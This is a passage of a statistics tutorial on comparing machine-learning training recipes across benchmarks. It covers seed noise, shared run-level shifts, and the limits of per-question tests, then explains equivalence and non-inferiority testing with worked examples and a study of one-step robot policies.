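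In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues broke down the variance of benchmark results into its sources and studied how it makes improvements harder to detect. According to Knopov and Shvai, who build on that work, noise from data sampling and arbitrary training choices is often about as large as the reported improvements.

### What a paired difference consists of

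Imagine training each recipe on a task with very many seeds and averaging the scores. The gap between the two averages is the true difference on that task. True differences vary from task to task, and τ (tau) is their standard deviation. Any single run lands somewhat above or below its recipe's average, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of those deviations. The number in the results table is then

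observed difference = true difference on the task + seed noise of B's run − seed noise of A's run.

The three parts are independent, so their variances add, and the observed differences have variance τ² + 2σ². If one recipe is noisier than the other, 2σ² becomes σ_A² + σ_B².

The eight differences in the running example have a variance of 3.03, so τ² + 2σ² is about 3. With one run per cell, the researcher has only this equation for the two unknowns.

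If there is no seed noise (σ = 0), then τ is 1.74 points and the table shows the true differences. B would be 3 points better on task 4 and 2 points worse on task 8, and it would make sense to choose a recipe for each task separately. If instead the true difference is the same on every task (τ = 0), then σ is 1.23 points, B is probably about 0.6 points better everywhere, and the variation between tasks in the table comes from seed noise. B would then win each task with probability 0.64, or about five tasks out of eight, as observed. In about 42% of such experiments, B would lose at least one task by 2 points or more.

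Both explanations fit the data, and so does any mixture of the two, so the researcher can't make any claim about a particular task. If σ is 1.23, the 95% interval for B's true lead on task 4, where its observed lead is largest, is 3.0 ± 3.4 points, so even the sign is uncertain.

A second run in every cell would separate seed noise from real variation across tasks in the difference between recipes. Two runs of the same recipe on the same task differ only through their seeds, so the spread between them estimates the seed standard deviation, σ. Subtracting 2σ² from the variance of single-run differences then leaves τ², the variance of the true difference across tasks. For the eight tasks, this takes 32 runs instead of 16.

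### How large seed noise is

Published measurements of σ range from almost nothing to more than 16 points. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models trained with six seeds, uses a rule that makes such figures easier to read. Two single runs must differ by more than 2.77σ before their gap stands out from seed noise, because the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and 1.96 × √2 is 2.77. Applied to the standard deviations that Knopov and Shvai calculated for three tasks in MultiBERTs, all trained with one recipe, the rule gives these thresholds:

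| Task | Test examples | σ (points) | Gap that stands out from seed noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 9,815 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 872 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| RTE (like MNLI, with little data) | 277 | 6.1 | 16.9 |

On RTE, two runs of the same recipe differ by more than 5.8 points half the time. A task this noisy also adds noise to any average that includes it. With a separate run in each cell, seed noise gives the average difference over these three tasks a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Without RTE, the standard deviation is 0.4 points.

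Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned two language models with ten seeds on each of twelve tasks. For the older model, RoBERTa-large, the standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.06 points on duplicate-question detection to 16.8 on a task about causes and effects. (Their table labels these figures as variances, but their formula takes the square root.) On one task with two possible answers, accuracy averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 16.7 points, which probably means that some runs ended up near chance. Results tended to vary less on tasks with more training data, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39.

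Seed noise can also be skewed. Knopov and Shvai also analysed 1,000 runs of one small image classifier. Most scores lay close together, but a tenth were at least 2 points below the median and the worst was 8 points below. A single run will usually miss a rare bad seed, but if it hits one, the recipe looks much worse than it is.

A recipe that looks stable on its training objective can still be noisy on the benchmarks people use to compare recipes. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure language models made up of many expert sub-networks, trained two small models, one conventional and one with experts, using five seeds each. The loss on general text, which measures how badly a model predicts it, had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was 0.17 for the conventional model and 0.08 for the one with experts,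 while their averages differed by only 0.01.

The noise also depends on the recipe. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares a method that tunes a model by optimising an image with two more conventional methods. On one task, three seeds of the image method scored between 68.4% and 83.2%, while the scores for each of the other methods spanned at most 1.6 points. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), two ways of fine-tuning a model had standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.6 points on the same trivia questions. So a researcher can't assume that σ for a familiar baseline also applies to a new recipe.

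What the seed controls also matters. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, each method's three runs used different initial weights but the same order of training data. The paper rightly calls its standard deviations a lower bound. In MultiBERTs, Knopov and Shvai traced more of the variance to the seed of the final fine-tuning stage than to the pretraining seed, though both contributed. They conclude that a run should repeat every random stage that the compared methods would repeat. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) did this for five sequences of training stages, rerunning each from the start with three seeds. Typical variation between seeds on its measure of the model's political agreement ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across models and training sequences.

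### One model per task, or one model for all of them

The same results table can come from two different experiments, and any statistics package will accept it either way. In the first experiment, the researcher fine-tunes a separate model for every cell, so eight tasks and two recipes take 16 training runs. In the second, the researcher trains one model with each recipe and scores both models on all eight benchmarks, so the 16 numbers come from two training runs. People usually evaluate general-purpose language models in the second way.

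When every cell has its own run, seed noise averages out over tasks, because a lucky run on task 1 doesn't affect the result on task 2. The average difference over T tasks has variance (τ² + 2σ²)/T, where τ² is the variance of the true difference across tasks and σ² is the seed variance of a single run. The square of the ordinary standard error estimates this variance. Doubling the number of tasks halves the variance, even with one run per cell.

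When one model supplies a whole column, its seed can raise or lower all its scores together. Let ω (omega) be the standard deviation of this shared shift from run to run, with σ now covering only the noise specific to each task. Each recipe has its own shift, so the variance of the average difference becomes

(τ² + 2σ²)/T + 2ω².

The second term does not contain T, so adding tasks never reduces it. If ω is 1 point, the standard error of the average difference can't fall below 1.41 points, and a correct 95% interval can't be narrower than plus or minus 2.8 points.

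This shared error does not show up in the spread of the differences. If B's one run was lucky and gained 2 points on every task, all eight differences go up by 2, but their spread and the standard error calculated from it stay the same. In the running example with ω at 1 point, the ordinary 95% interval would contain the true average difference only about 62% of the time. With 100 tasks it would contain it only about 19% of the time, because the interval gets narrower while the shared error stays the same size.

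The Wilcoxon and binomial tests fail for the same reason, since they treat the tasks as independent. When all eight tasks share one training run per recipe, an unlucky seed can make a recipe lose on all of them. If the recipes are equal, ω is 1 point and the other noise matches the running example, one recipe wins all eight tasks about 16% of the time, compared with the 0.8% assumed by the binomial test. Using label swapping to justify these tests for hand-picked tasks also requires a separate training run in every cell.

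Few papers report ω, but repeated runs give some idea of its size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one Greek reasoning recipe with three seeds, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test covering mathematics, common sense and logic. Most of the low run's deficit came from logic, where it scored 35.6 against 56.2 and 54.0, so much of the loss was specific to one task. But that run also left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the others. Leaving out that line would affect the model's score on every benchmark that grades it, and would show up as a shared shift.

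*Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found less variation between seeds. It trained each method three times and scored every model on six benchmarks. The six-benchmark averages had standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.38 points across seeds. Averaging over benchmarks does not reduce the shift they share, so ω was probably no more than a few tenths of a point. But the differences between methods were nearly as small. Under one of the paper's two data-sampling settings, the new method beat a simpler baseline by 0.65 points with one seed and lost to it by 0.20 with another.

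Knopov's comparison of two ways to train an image classifier, which failed the equivalence test described earlier, also reused each method's runs across five test sets. The average gap ranges from −0.004 to +0.016 depending on which of the two runs represents each method, so some choices put it outside the equivalence margin of 0.01.

### When the usual interval is too wide or too narrow

The usual interval for an average difference takes the standard deviation of the paired differences, divides it by the square root of the number of tasks, and multiplies the result by a factor from the t distribution. For the eight tasks it runs from −0.8 to 2.1 points. Whether that is the right width depends on how many runs the table contains and on what the researcher wants to know. The correct variances are:

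| | Average over these T tasks only | Average over all tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Separate run in every cell | 2σ²/T | (τ² + 2σ²)/T |
| One model per recipe for all tasks | 2σ²/T + 2ω² | (τ² + 2σ²)/T + 2ω² |

The usual interval always estimates the top right entry. If the researcher cares only about these eight tasks, perhaps because they are the eight things a product has to do, variation in the true differences across tasks isn't noise. The usual interval includes it anyway, so it is too wide.

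The size of σ can change the conclusion. If repeated runs had shown that σ is 0.5 points, the average lead over these eight tasks would have a standard error of 0.25 instead of 0.62. The 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.1 points, and B would be better on this suite. If σ were 1.23, the usual interval would be about right. A researcher with one run per cell can't tell these two cases apart. The usual interval is at least the cautious choice here, since it allows for the largest seed noise that the data suggest.

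With shared runs, the usual interval is too narrow for any claim about tasks in general. For a fixed suite, treating real variation between tasks as noise widens the interval, while leaving out ω narrows it, and the second error soon outweighs the first. In the running example, the interval is too narrow once ω exceeds about 0.44 points, even if all the variation between the eight differences is real. An interval that is too narrow can lead to a false claim of parity as easily as a false claim of superiority, because it may fit inside the margin only when ω is left out.

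### Tests over questions compare two models

Some researchers avoid the shortage of tasks by testing on individual questions, since a benchmark may have thousands. They usually use McNemar's test, which, as *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) explains, discards every question that both models get right or both get wrong. The test then checks whether the remaining questions split evenly between the models. Suppose task 4 has 1,000 questions, and only B's model is right on 90 of them while only A's model is right on 60. B's model leads by 3.0 points, and the 90 to 60 split gives a p-value of about 0.02.

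That result is sound, but it applies only to these two models. The test treats the questions as random and the models as fixed, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. Two runs of the same recipe also produce different models. Bui and colleagues found that pairs of RoBERTa models trained identically except for the seed gave different answers to about 20% of the questions in one yes-or-no task. If two runs of the same recipe disagree on 150 of 1,000 questions and σ is 1.23 points, McNemar's test will show a significant difference about 15% of the time. With the 4.4-point standard deviation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured, it will do so about two times in three.

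This is the right test for choosing between two finished models. *Maya a1* (2026) uses it to compare pairs of models on the same items, and also requires a gap of at least 5 points, a threshold set before seeing the results. A team choosing a recipe for its next model needs to know whether the difference would hold if both models were retrained, and testing one model from each recipe on thousands of questions can't show that.

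A bootstrap over questions has the same limit. It draws many new sets of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap on each to see how much it varies, but the trained models stay the same.

Knopov and Shvai simulated two equally good recipes with 2 to 12 runs each, scored every run on one shared test set, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. When seed noise dominated, the 95% interval from resampling questions contained the true difference between the recipes only about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't improve coverage, because averaging over more runs narrows this interval at the same rate as it makes the estimate more accurate. The 53% corresponds to seed noise about two and a half times as large as the question noise that doesn't cancel between runs, which is not an extreme ratio.

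Resampling both runs and questions fixed most of the problem, but only with enough runs. In the same setting, this two-level interval contained the true value 84% of the time with two runs per method and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight.

*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, accounts for variation from both the test set and the training seed, using three seeds per recipe. It takes the variance from resampling the people in its test videos and adds s²/3 for each recipe, where s is the standard deviation of that recipe's scores across seeds. If resampling alone gives a standard error of 0.5 points and s is 1.23 for both recipes, the combined standard error is 1.12. The paper's formula also uses a larger multiplier because s is estimated from only three seeds, so the 95% interval grows from about ±1 point to ±2.7.

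In real comparisons, the seed often affects scores more than the sampling of test questions does. Singh compared ways of compressing language models, varying only the seed for calibration, the step in which a method adjusts to a sample of data. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the seed moved accuracy by 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from test questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, the two sources of variation were about equal. In five of eight comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the seed. Averages over five seeds were steadier, and in six of the eight comparisons the ranking stayed the same in more than 95% of resamplings of seeds and questions together.

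In the Greek study, a 1,000-question test gives an error bar of about 3.4 points, and training noise was roughly twice as large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had in effect assumed that training noise was zero, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, however, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true standard deviation.

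### A null result that depended on the seed

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran into this problem with self-training, in which a language model learns from its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on 256 mathematics problems per round. One self-training method, STaR, kept only the solutions that reached the known correct answer. The other had no answer key and kept the solutions that agreed with the majority of eight attempts. A third model learned by distillation, from the solutions of a much larger model.

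With the first seed, the two self-training methods looked similar. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose by 5.6 points with STaR and by 4.0 with majority voting. Xu and colleagues also compared what share of the problems that changed status were losses, and found no significant difference (p = 0.406). Someone who took this to mean the methods were equal would have concluded that the answer key is unnecessary.

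With two more seeds, STaR gained 5.6 and 6.9 points, while majority voting lost 2.8 and 1.0. The gap between the methods was about 8 points with each of these seeds, compared with 1.6 with the first.

The later runs used a subset of 175 problems, which could explain some of the change, so Xu and colleagues rescored the first run on the same 175. On those problems, majority voting lost 0.55 problems for each one it gained in the first run, compared with 1.53 and 1.33 with the other two seeds, so the reversal came from the seed. On a separate set of 60 competition problems, majority voting changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points over three seeds.

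Even this doesn't settle the comparison. A t-test on three accuracy changes per method gives a p-value of about 0.1. Xu and colleagues decline to pool the seeds into one test because three are too few to represent the seeds they could have drawn. They conclude only that the design of the majority-vote method does not determine its outcome. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for agreeing with the majority, with the same data in the same order for each run. All three runs collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three rounds respectively.

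Distillation, by contrast, gained between 13 and 16 points on the competition problems with every seed. An effect that large would have been visible in a single run, though its size would still have been uncertain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models with reinforcement learning, similarly accepts a single seed for a measured speed-up, but not for a 2-point accuracy gain or a claim that a method is stable. It also argues that one run is enough when variation within the run, such as the spread between prompts, shows that variation between seeds must be small. This seems too generous for comparing recipes, because the spread between prompts describes one trained model and doesn't limit how much the next one could differ.

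Comparing many runs can reveal an effect that a single pair of runs can't. In one comparison by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, training only on examples with written-out reasoning beat a two-stage recipe by 6.3 points, less than the 7.7-point difference between their reruns. Over the project, though, their six reasoning-only models averaged 73.6 and their nine two-stage models averaged 66.7. A test that shuffled the recipe labels among these 15 runs gave p = 0.0008.

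The runs came from different stages of the project and used different versions of the training data. When the test reshuffled labels only among models trained on the same version, the p-value was 0.125. The lowest p-value this stricter test could have given was 0.0625. On a second base model, with one run per recipe, the order of the recipes reversed.

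## How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test assumes that the recipes differ by at least the margin, whereas the paired tests discussed so far assume that they do not differ. The researcher can claim parity only if the data justify rejecting the assumed difference.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Let Δ be the true average difference between the recipes, B minus A, and let δ be the margin. An ordinary test's null hypothesis is that Δ is zero, while an equivalence test's is that Δ is at or below −δ or at or above +δ. Rejecting the equivalence test's null hypothesis leaves only the values between −δ and +δ.

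This changes which mistake the significance level controls. Calling two recipes equal when they differ by more than the margin is a false negative in an ordinary test, and the significance level does not limit how often it happens. In an equivalence test it is a false positive, so the researcher can hold its rate to 5%. The investigators in the octreotide trial had a 95% chance of missing a worthwhile difference. With an equivalence test, they would have had at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the treatments equivalent within that difference.

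The standard procedure comes from drug regulation, where a company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. Schuirmann (1987), who was at the US Food and Drug Administration, worked out the procedure's properties in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. He also stated that a study that fails the test has not shown that the products are equivalent, but that a further study of the same products might.

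Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, compared coding agents that wrote a plan before fixing a software bug with agents that started work directly. On 40 tasks with a tight limit on text, the planning agents succeeded 10 percentage points less often. The difference was not significant (p = 0.099), so treating non-significance as equivalence would have led to the conclusion that the two workflows were equal. However, an equivalence test with a margin of ±10 points gave a p-value of 0.50. The observed gap was exactly as large as the margin, so the data were as compatible with a true gap slightly larger than the margin as with one slightly smaller. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a substantial penalty for planning remained possible.

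### Two tests, and the larger p-value

The null hypothesis has two halves, so the procedure tests each half separately. This is where the name "two one-sided tests", or TOST, comes from. With an average observed difference d̄ and its standard error SE, the two statistics are

t₁ = (d̄ + δ) / SE and t₂ = (d̄ − δ) / SE.

A large positive t₁ is evidence that the true difference lies above −δ, and a large negative t₂ is evidence that it lies below +δ. Each is an ordinary t statistic measured from one edge of the margin instead of from zero. The researcher can claim parity only if both tests reject at the 5% level, so the p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two p-values.

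In the running example, d̄ is 0.625 and SE is 0.62, with seven degrees of freedom:

| Margin | t₁ | p | t₂ | p | TOST p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 2.64 | 0.017 | −0.61 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| ±2 points | 4.26 | 0.002 | −2.23 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

With a margin of one point, the data rule out B being worse than A by a point or more, but not B being better by a point or more, so the researcher cannot claim parity. With a margin of two points, the data rule out a difference of two points or more in either direction, so the researcher can claim parity.

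The two tests need no correction such as Holm's, because both have to succeed. If the recipes are not equivalent, one half of the null hypothesis is true, and a false claim of equivalence requires rejecting that half, which happens at most 5% of the time. Knopov and Shvai rely on the same argument when they apply TOST to repeated training runs. Because the runs of the two recipes are independent rather than paired, they use Welch's t-test, which allows the recipes to have different amounts of seed noise.

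*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists, gives an example in which only the larger p-value needs to be reported. An earlier study had found that seeing organic food makes people judge others more harshly. In a replication with 184 participants, the average judgment was 5.25 in the control group and 5.22 in the organic group, and the equivalence margin was 0.384 points on a seven-point scale. The two one-sided tests gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. The result is reported as "equivalent, p = 0.004", because if the test with the larger p-value is significant, the other is too.

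Hauck and Anderson proposed a rival procedure that uses the difference between the two p-values instead of the larger one. It always has more power than TOST, but Schuirmann points out that it can declare equivalence however noisy the study is. For example, if the p-values are 0.44 and 0.40, the study cannot rule out a difference in either direction, yet the rival procedure declares equivalence because the p-values differ by only 0.04. TOST never declares equivalence once the standard error is too large. Schuirmann concedes that TOST is too cautious in moderately imprecise studies, and thought the best procedure might be a compromise. Thirty years later, Lakens judged that the small gain in power from newer alternatives did not justify their complexity.

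### The same test as a confidence interval

TOST at the 5% level gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. To prove this, let t* be the value that a t statistic exceeds 5% of the time by chance, which is 1.895 for seven degrees of freedom.

- The lower test rejects when (d̄ + δ)/SE > t*, which rearranges to d̄ − t* × SE > −δ.
- The upper test rejects when (d̄ − δ)/SE < −t*, which rearranges to d̄ + t* × SE < δ.

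The left-hand sides of the rearranged conditions are the lower and upper ends of the 90% interval, so both tests reject exactly when both ends are inside the margin. The interval is 90% because it leaves out 5% on each side, one side for each one-sided test. The chance of falsely claiming parity is still at most 5%, so using a 90% interval does not relax the standard.

The 90% interval for the eight tasks is 0.625 ± 1.895 × 0.62, or −0.54 to +1.79. It extends beyond a margin of ±1 but fits within ±2, which matches the table.

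The interval also shows that the researcher's problem is mainly precision. If the average difference had been exactly zero, with the same spread between tasks, the interval would have been −1.17 to +1.17, and the test for parity at ±1 would still have failed, with a p-value of 0.074. No average difference could have passed with this standard error. Passing at ±1 is possible only if the standard error is below 1/1.895, or 0.53 points, and working out how many runs and tasks that takes requires a power calculation.

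The interval gives the narrowest margin that these data would support, about ±1.8 points. The researcher can't adopt that margin, because any data set will pass the test if the margin is chosen to fit it. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval together with the margin, so that readers can apply a different margin if they prefer one.

Any error in the SE also affects an equivalence test. The pass at ±2 assumes a separate training run in every cell. If all eight of a recipe's scores had come from one model, and the shift shared by a run's scores (ω) had a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the correct standard error would be about 1.54 instead of 0.62. The 90% interval would then extend past 3 points, and the test would no longer support parity at ±2.

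### A version that uses ranks

The t-based test assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, and eight differences are too few to confirm this. A researcher can instead use the Wilcoxon test for equivalence in the same way. They subtract δ from every difference and test whether the results tend to be negative, then add δ to every original difference and test whether those results tend to be positive.

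This also has an interval form, named after Hodges and Lehmann. The researcher averages the differences for every pair of tasks, including each task paired with itself. Eight tasks give 36 averages, from −2.0 to +3.0, and their median, 0.55, is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate of the typical difference. To get the interval, the researcher drops the same number of averages from each end. Dropping the five smallest and five largest leaves an interval from −0.80 to +1.95.

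The Wilcoxon test determines how many pair averages to cut off, because the number of pair averages above any value equals B's rank total after subtracting that value from every difference. A total of 5 or less has a probability of 10/256, or 3.9%, while 6 or less has a probability of 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit. The confidence level is therefore 92%, the closest to 90% that eight tasks allow without going below it. The interval fits inside ±2 by only 0.05 points, and the p-value at that margin is 0.039. The interval does not fit inside ±1, so the test does not show parity at that margin.

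An equivalence version of the binomial test is stricter still. With eight tasks, it can show equivalence only if at most one difference is above +δ and at most one is below −δ. At a margin of ±2 points, it does not show equivalence, because B leads by 3.0 points on task 4 and 2.1 points on task 7.

The smallest possible p-value also limits an equivalence test, but here it makes parity harder to show. In a rank-based version, each of the two one-sided tests has a smallest possible p-value of 1/2ⁿ with n tasks. With four tasks that is 0.0625, so the test can never show parity at the 5% level, even if all four differences are within a hundredth of a point of zero. With five tasks it is 0.031, so the test can show parity, but only if all five differences lie inside the margin, because a single difference outside raises the p-value to at least 0.0625. With six tasks, the test can still show parity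 if one difference falls slightly outside the margin.

With five tasks, a researcher who treats a non-significant rank-based paired test as proof of equality can always claim that the recipes are equal. The rank-based equivalence test instead requires the difference on every task to fall within the equivalence margin. The t-based equivalence test does not need at least five tasks and can show equivalence with four, or even two, but it then depends heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed.

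A rank-based equivalence test can pass even when one recipe does much worse on a minority of tasks. Suppose recipe B scores within a tenth of a point of A on 90 of 100 tasks and 20 points lower on the other ten. Its average is about 2 points lower. More than 80% of the pair averages come from two tasks where the scores barely differ, so the Hodges–Lehmann interval is within a tenth of a point of zero, and the rank-based test passes with a margin of ±1 point. The 90% interval for the mean runs from about −3 to −1, so the t-based test fails. The rank-based test is correct about the typical task, but a team that deploys B on all 100 tasks will also care about the ten large losses.

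### Testing only whether the new recipe is worse

Researchers who want to switch to a cheaper recipe usually don't mind if it is better, so they only need to rule out that it is worse by more than the margin. A non-inferiority test does this with one half of TOST, the test against −δ. Lakens describes the opposite test, which keeps only the upper bound, and notes that it would have suited the organic-food replication because the original study had predicted an effect in one direction.

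If B is the cheaper recipe, the eight tasks pass this test at a one-point margin (p = 0.017). With 95% confidence, B is at most 0.54 points worse than A. The experiment therefore shows that B is non-inferior, which is all a team needs in order to switch, even though it can't show parity within ±1 point.

The conclusion depends on which recipe is cheaper. If A is cheaper, the team has to rule out that A is worse than B by a point or more. That test is the other half of TOST, and its p-value is 0.28, so these data don't support switching to A. The researcher therefore has to choose the direction of the test before the experiment, based on which recipe the team would like to adopt. Choosing it after seeing that B is ahead amounts to running both tests and reporting the more favorable one.

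A non-inferiority test is the wrong choice when a surprising improvement would matter as much as a loss. For example, a team that reimplements a published recipe wants the scores to match, and a score that is 3 points too high may mean that test data leaked into training. A non-inferiority test is also wrong for a claim that a component of a recipe has no effect. A paper that has shown only non-inferiority should not state that two recipes "perform equally well", because B might be much better.

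### Why high power plus non-significance is not enough

The researcher's original argument lacked the premise that the test would very probably have found a difference large enough to matter. One way to repair it is to check the test's power. Schuirmann calls this the power approach, and it was standard in drug studies before TOST. An analyst tests for a difference at the 5% level. If the result is not significant, the analyst estimates the test's power to detect a difference equal to the margin, and declares the drugs equivalent if the estimated power is at least 80%.

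This is much better than ignoring power, but it can give absurd results. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units, there are 10 degrees of freedom, and the observed difference is 10 units:

| Standard error | Power approach | TOST |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Equivalent | Not shown (90% interval −0.9 to 20.9) |
| 2 | Not equivalent | Equivalent (90% interval 6.4 to 13.6) |

With a standard error of 6, a difference of 10 is not significant and the estimated power just exceeds 80%, so the drugs pass. With a standard error of 2, the study estimates the true difference much more precisely and places it well inside the margin, but the observed difference of 10 is now significant, so the drugs fail. TOST always allows a larger observed difference when the study is more precise, as it should.

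The power approach also doesn't control the rate of false equivalence claims. Schuirmann calculated how often it declares equivalence when the true difference is exactly at the margin. The worst-case rate was 6% with 10 degrees of freedom, 9.6% with 40 and 11.9% with 100, and it approaches 20% as the degrees of freedom increase. Many users had wrongly assumed that the rate was 5%, the level of the significance test, and others that it was 20%, which is one minus the required power. With TOST, the rate stays at or below the 5% that the analyst chose.

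In very precise studies, the power approach makes the opposite error. Schuirmann considered a study with 40 degrees of freedom and a margin of eight standard errors on each side. If the drugs are identical, the power approach declares them equivalent 95% of the time. If the true difference is six-tenths of the margin, it almost never does, although the drugs are still equivalent by the analyst's own definition.

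In one of his comparisons, the power approach was more likely than TOST to recognise truly equivalent drugs whose difference was close to the margin, but its false-claim rate was 9.6%. When he ran TOST at a 9.5% significance level instead of 5%, it did at least as well as the power approach across the whole range. He concluded that TOST, with a suitable significance level, always has better properties.

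A non-significant test with high power is evidence against a large difference, but a researcher who knows the power also knows the standard error and can calculate the interval directly. In the running example, a reader learns more from the interval of −0.54 to +1.79 than from the p-value and a power estimate together, and the interval is useful whether or not the result is significant.

### When a difference is both significant and negligible

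An ordinary test and an equivalence test evaluate different hypotheses, so their results can combine in four ways, which Lakens shows in a diagram. The running example can produce all four. In the hypothetical forty-task version from earlier, which repeats each difference five times, the average lead is still 0.625 points, but the standard error falls to 0.26 and the 90% interval narrows to between 0.19 and 1.06. The ordinary t-test gives p = 0.02.

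| | Margin ±1 | Margin ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks (p = 0.34) | No detected difference, parity not shown | No detected difference, parity shown |
| 40 tasks (p = 0.02) | Different from zero, parity not shown | Different from zero, parity shown |

In the case with forty tasks and a two-point margin, B is better than A, but the difference is too small to matter for the decision. Someone using the power approach would have to reject equivalence because the difference is significant.

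marginaleffects' *Equivalence Tests*, a page of documentation for a statistics package, contains a real case. In a comparison of pigs fed soy and skim milk, the log of a measured concentration differed by −0.130, with a standard error of 0.053. The ordinary p-value was 0.015. The margin was ±0.223, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.25, and the two one-sided p-values were below 0.001 and 0.039, so the equivalence p-value was 0.039. The two feeds differed significantly and were also equivalent within the margin. The package prints all of these p-values side by side, which makes the combination easy to spot.

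Neither test can show that a difference is larger than the margin. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) propose three-sided testing, which adds tests for a true difference beyond the margin in either direction, and they report that this does not raise the error rate or reduce power. With forty tasks and a margin of ±1, three-sided testing would also be inconclusive, because the data are consistent with both a lead of half a point and a lead of 1.05 points.

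### A published example: robot policies that act in one step

*When One Step Is Enough* uses an equivalence test to check whether robots succeed as often when their policies generate an action in one step instead of several. Many recent robot policies use flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it towards a sensible action in small steps. Each step requires another pass through part of the neural network. The published policies use 4 to 10 steps, and using only one makes them 1.6 to 4.8 times faster. The test covered six policies with 450 million to 4.7 billion parameters, and a smaller baseline model.

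The researchers used a paired design, evaluating each trained model twice on every trial from the same initial conditions, once with the published number of steps and once with a single step. They did not retrain the models, so training seeds add no noise to the comparison. The conclusions apply to those trained models, not to the recipes that produced them.

Each trial either succeeds or fails, so the difference in success rates depends only on the trials where one version succeeded and the other failed. The researchers set a margin of ±3 percentage points and calculated a 90% interval for the difference, using a formula for paired proportions. They applied the strict three-way rule described earlier, under which an interval that crosses an edge of the margin is inconclusive.

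In simulation they made 36 comparisons across models and benchmarks:

| Verdict | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | 23 |
| Several steps better | 4 |
| One step better | 2 |
| Inconclusive | 7 |

On CALVIN, a benchmark where the robot has to complete five tasks in a row, a model called X-VLA succeeded 71.0% of the time with several steps and 70.0% with one. The gap is only one point, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.0 to +3.0, reaching the edge of the three-point margin, so the result was inconclusive. Another model, FLOWER, succeeded 78.5% of the time with several steps and 75.5% with one, and the interval was +0.4 to +4.6. That excludes zero, so several steps were significantly better, but the data can't show whether the advantage exceeds three points.

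Some of the real differences were large. On a set of longer tasks, the baseline model fell from 68.4% to 53.8% with one step. On a set of shorter tasks, SmolVLA, the smallest of the six policies, improved from 72.2% to 82.0%. Most of the gaps were in the smaller models and on longer tasks.

Passing an equivalence test at ±3 points means less when both versions almost always fail. On the hardest benchmark, SmolVLA succeeded in 1.2% of trials with several steps and 0.7% with one. Any two policies that bad will be within three points of each other, so the result doesn't show whether extra steps would help a policy that worked. The researchers note that scores near zero provide little information.

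The study also tested real robot arms on four kitchen tasks, with 100 trials per task for each version of each model, 4,800 trials in all. The experimenter did not know which version was running. None of the six pooled intervals fits inside the margin. The model π0.5 succeeded in 79.0% of trials with several steps and 78.5% with one, but 400 trials per version were too few to bring its interval, −3.0 to +4.0 percentage points, inside the margin. On one task, X-VLA failed all 100 trials in both versions, and even with these identical results the interval was ±2.6 points, which takes up most of the margin.

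The researchers correctly wrote that their real-world results showed no consistent advantage for several steps, "rather than asserting equivalence as in simulation". For one model, LAP, the success rates were 74.2% and 70.5%, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.0545. Under the faulty rule, this would have led to a claim of equality. The 90% interval for the difference was +0.7 to +6.8 percentage points, and the researchers said that they could not exclude a real advantage for several steps.

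Whether the simulation verdicts hold in other settings depends on details that the margin doesn't cover. In the published setting for π0.5, the robot carries out five actions before it plans again, and one step and ten steps both succeeded 94.4% of the time on the longer tasks. When the robot planned again after every action, ten steps succeeded 85.6% of the time and one step 64.2%. On the real robots, π0.5 with one step did 13 points worse at closing an oven and 10 points better at opening it, and these differences nearly cancelled in the pooled figure. In a separate task with 24 valid routes, using one step barely changed the success rate but cut the number of successful routes used from 19 to 8.

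## Choosing the margin and what must fall inside it

The results on the eight tasks are enough to show equivalence at a margin of two points but not at one. A claim of equivalence therefore means little unless the researcher states and justifies the margin. The researcher also has to decide whether the margin applies to the average over tasks or to each task.

### Reasons for a margin

The most direct way to justify a margin is to work out what switching recipes would cost. Suppose that recipe B saves a company $1,000 a month in computing costs. The company's model answers 100,000 questions a month, and staff spend 50 cents' worth of time correcting each wrong answer. Each percentage point of accuracy lost adds 1,000 wrong answers, which cost $500 a month to correct. The company therefore breaks even if B is two points less accurate, so two points is the largest margin it can justify.

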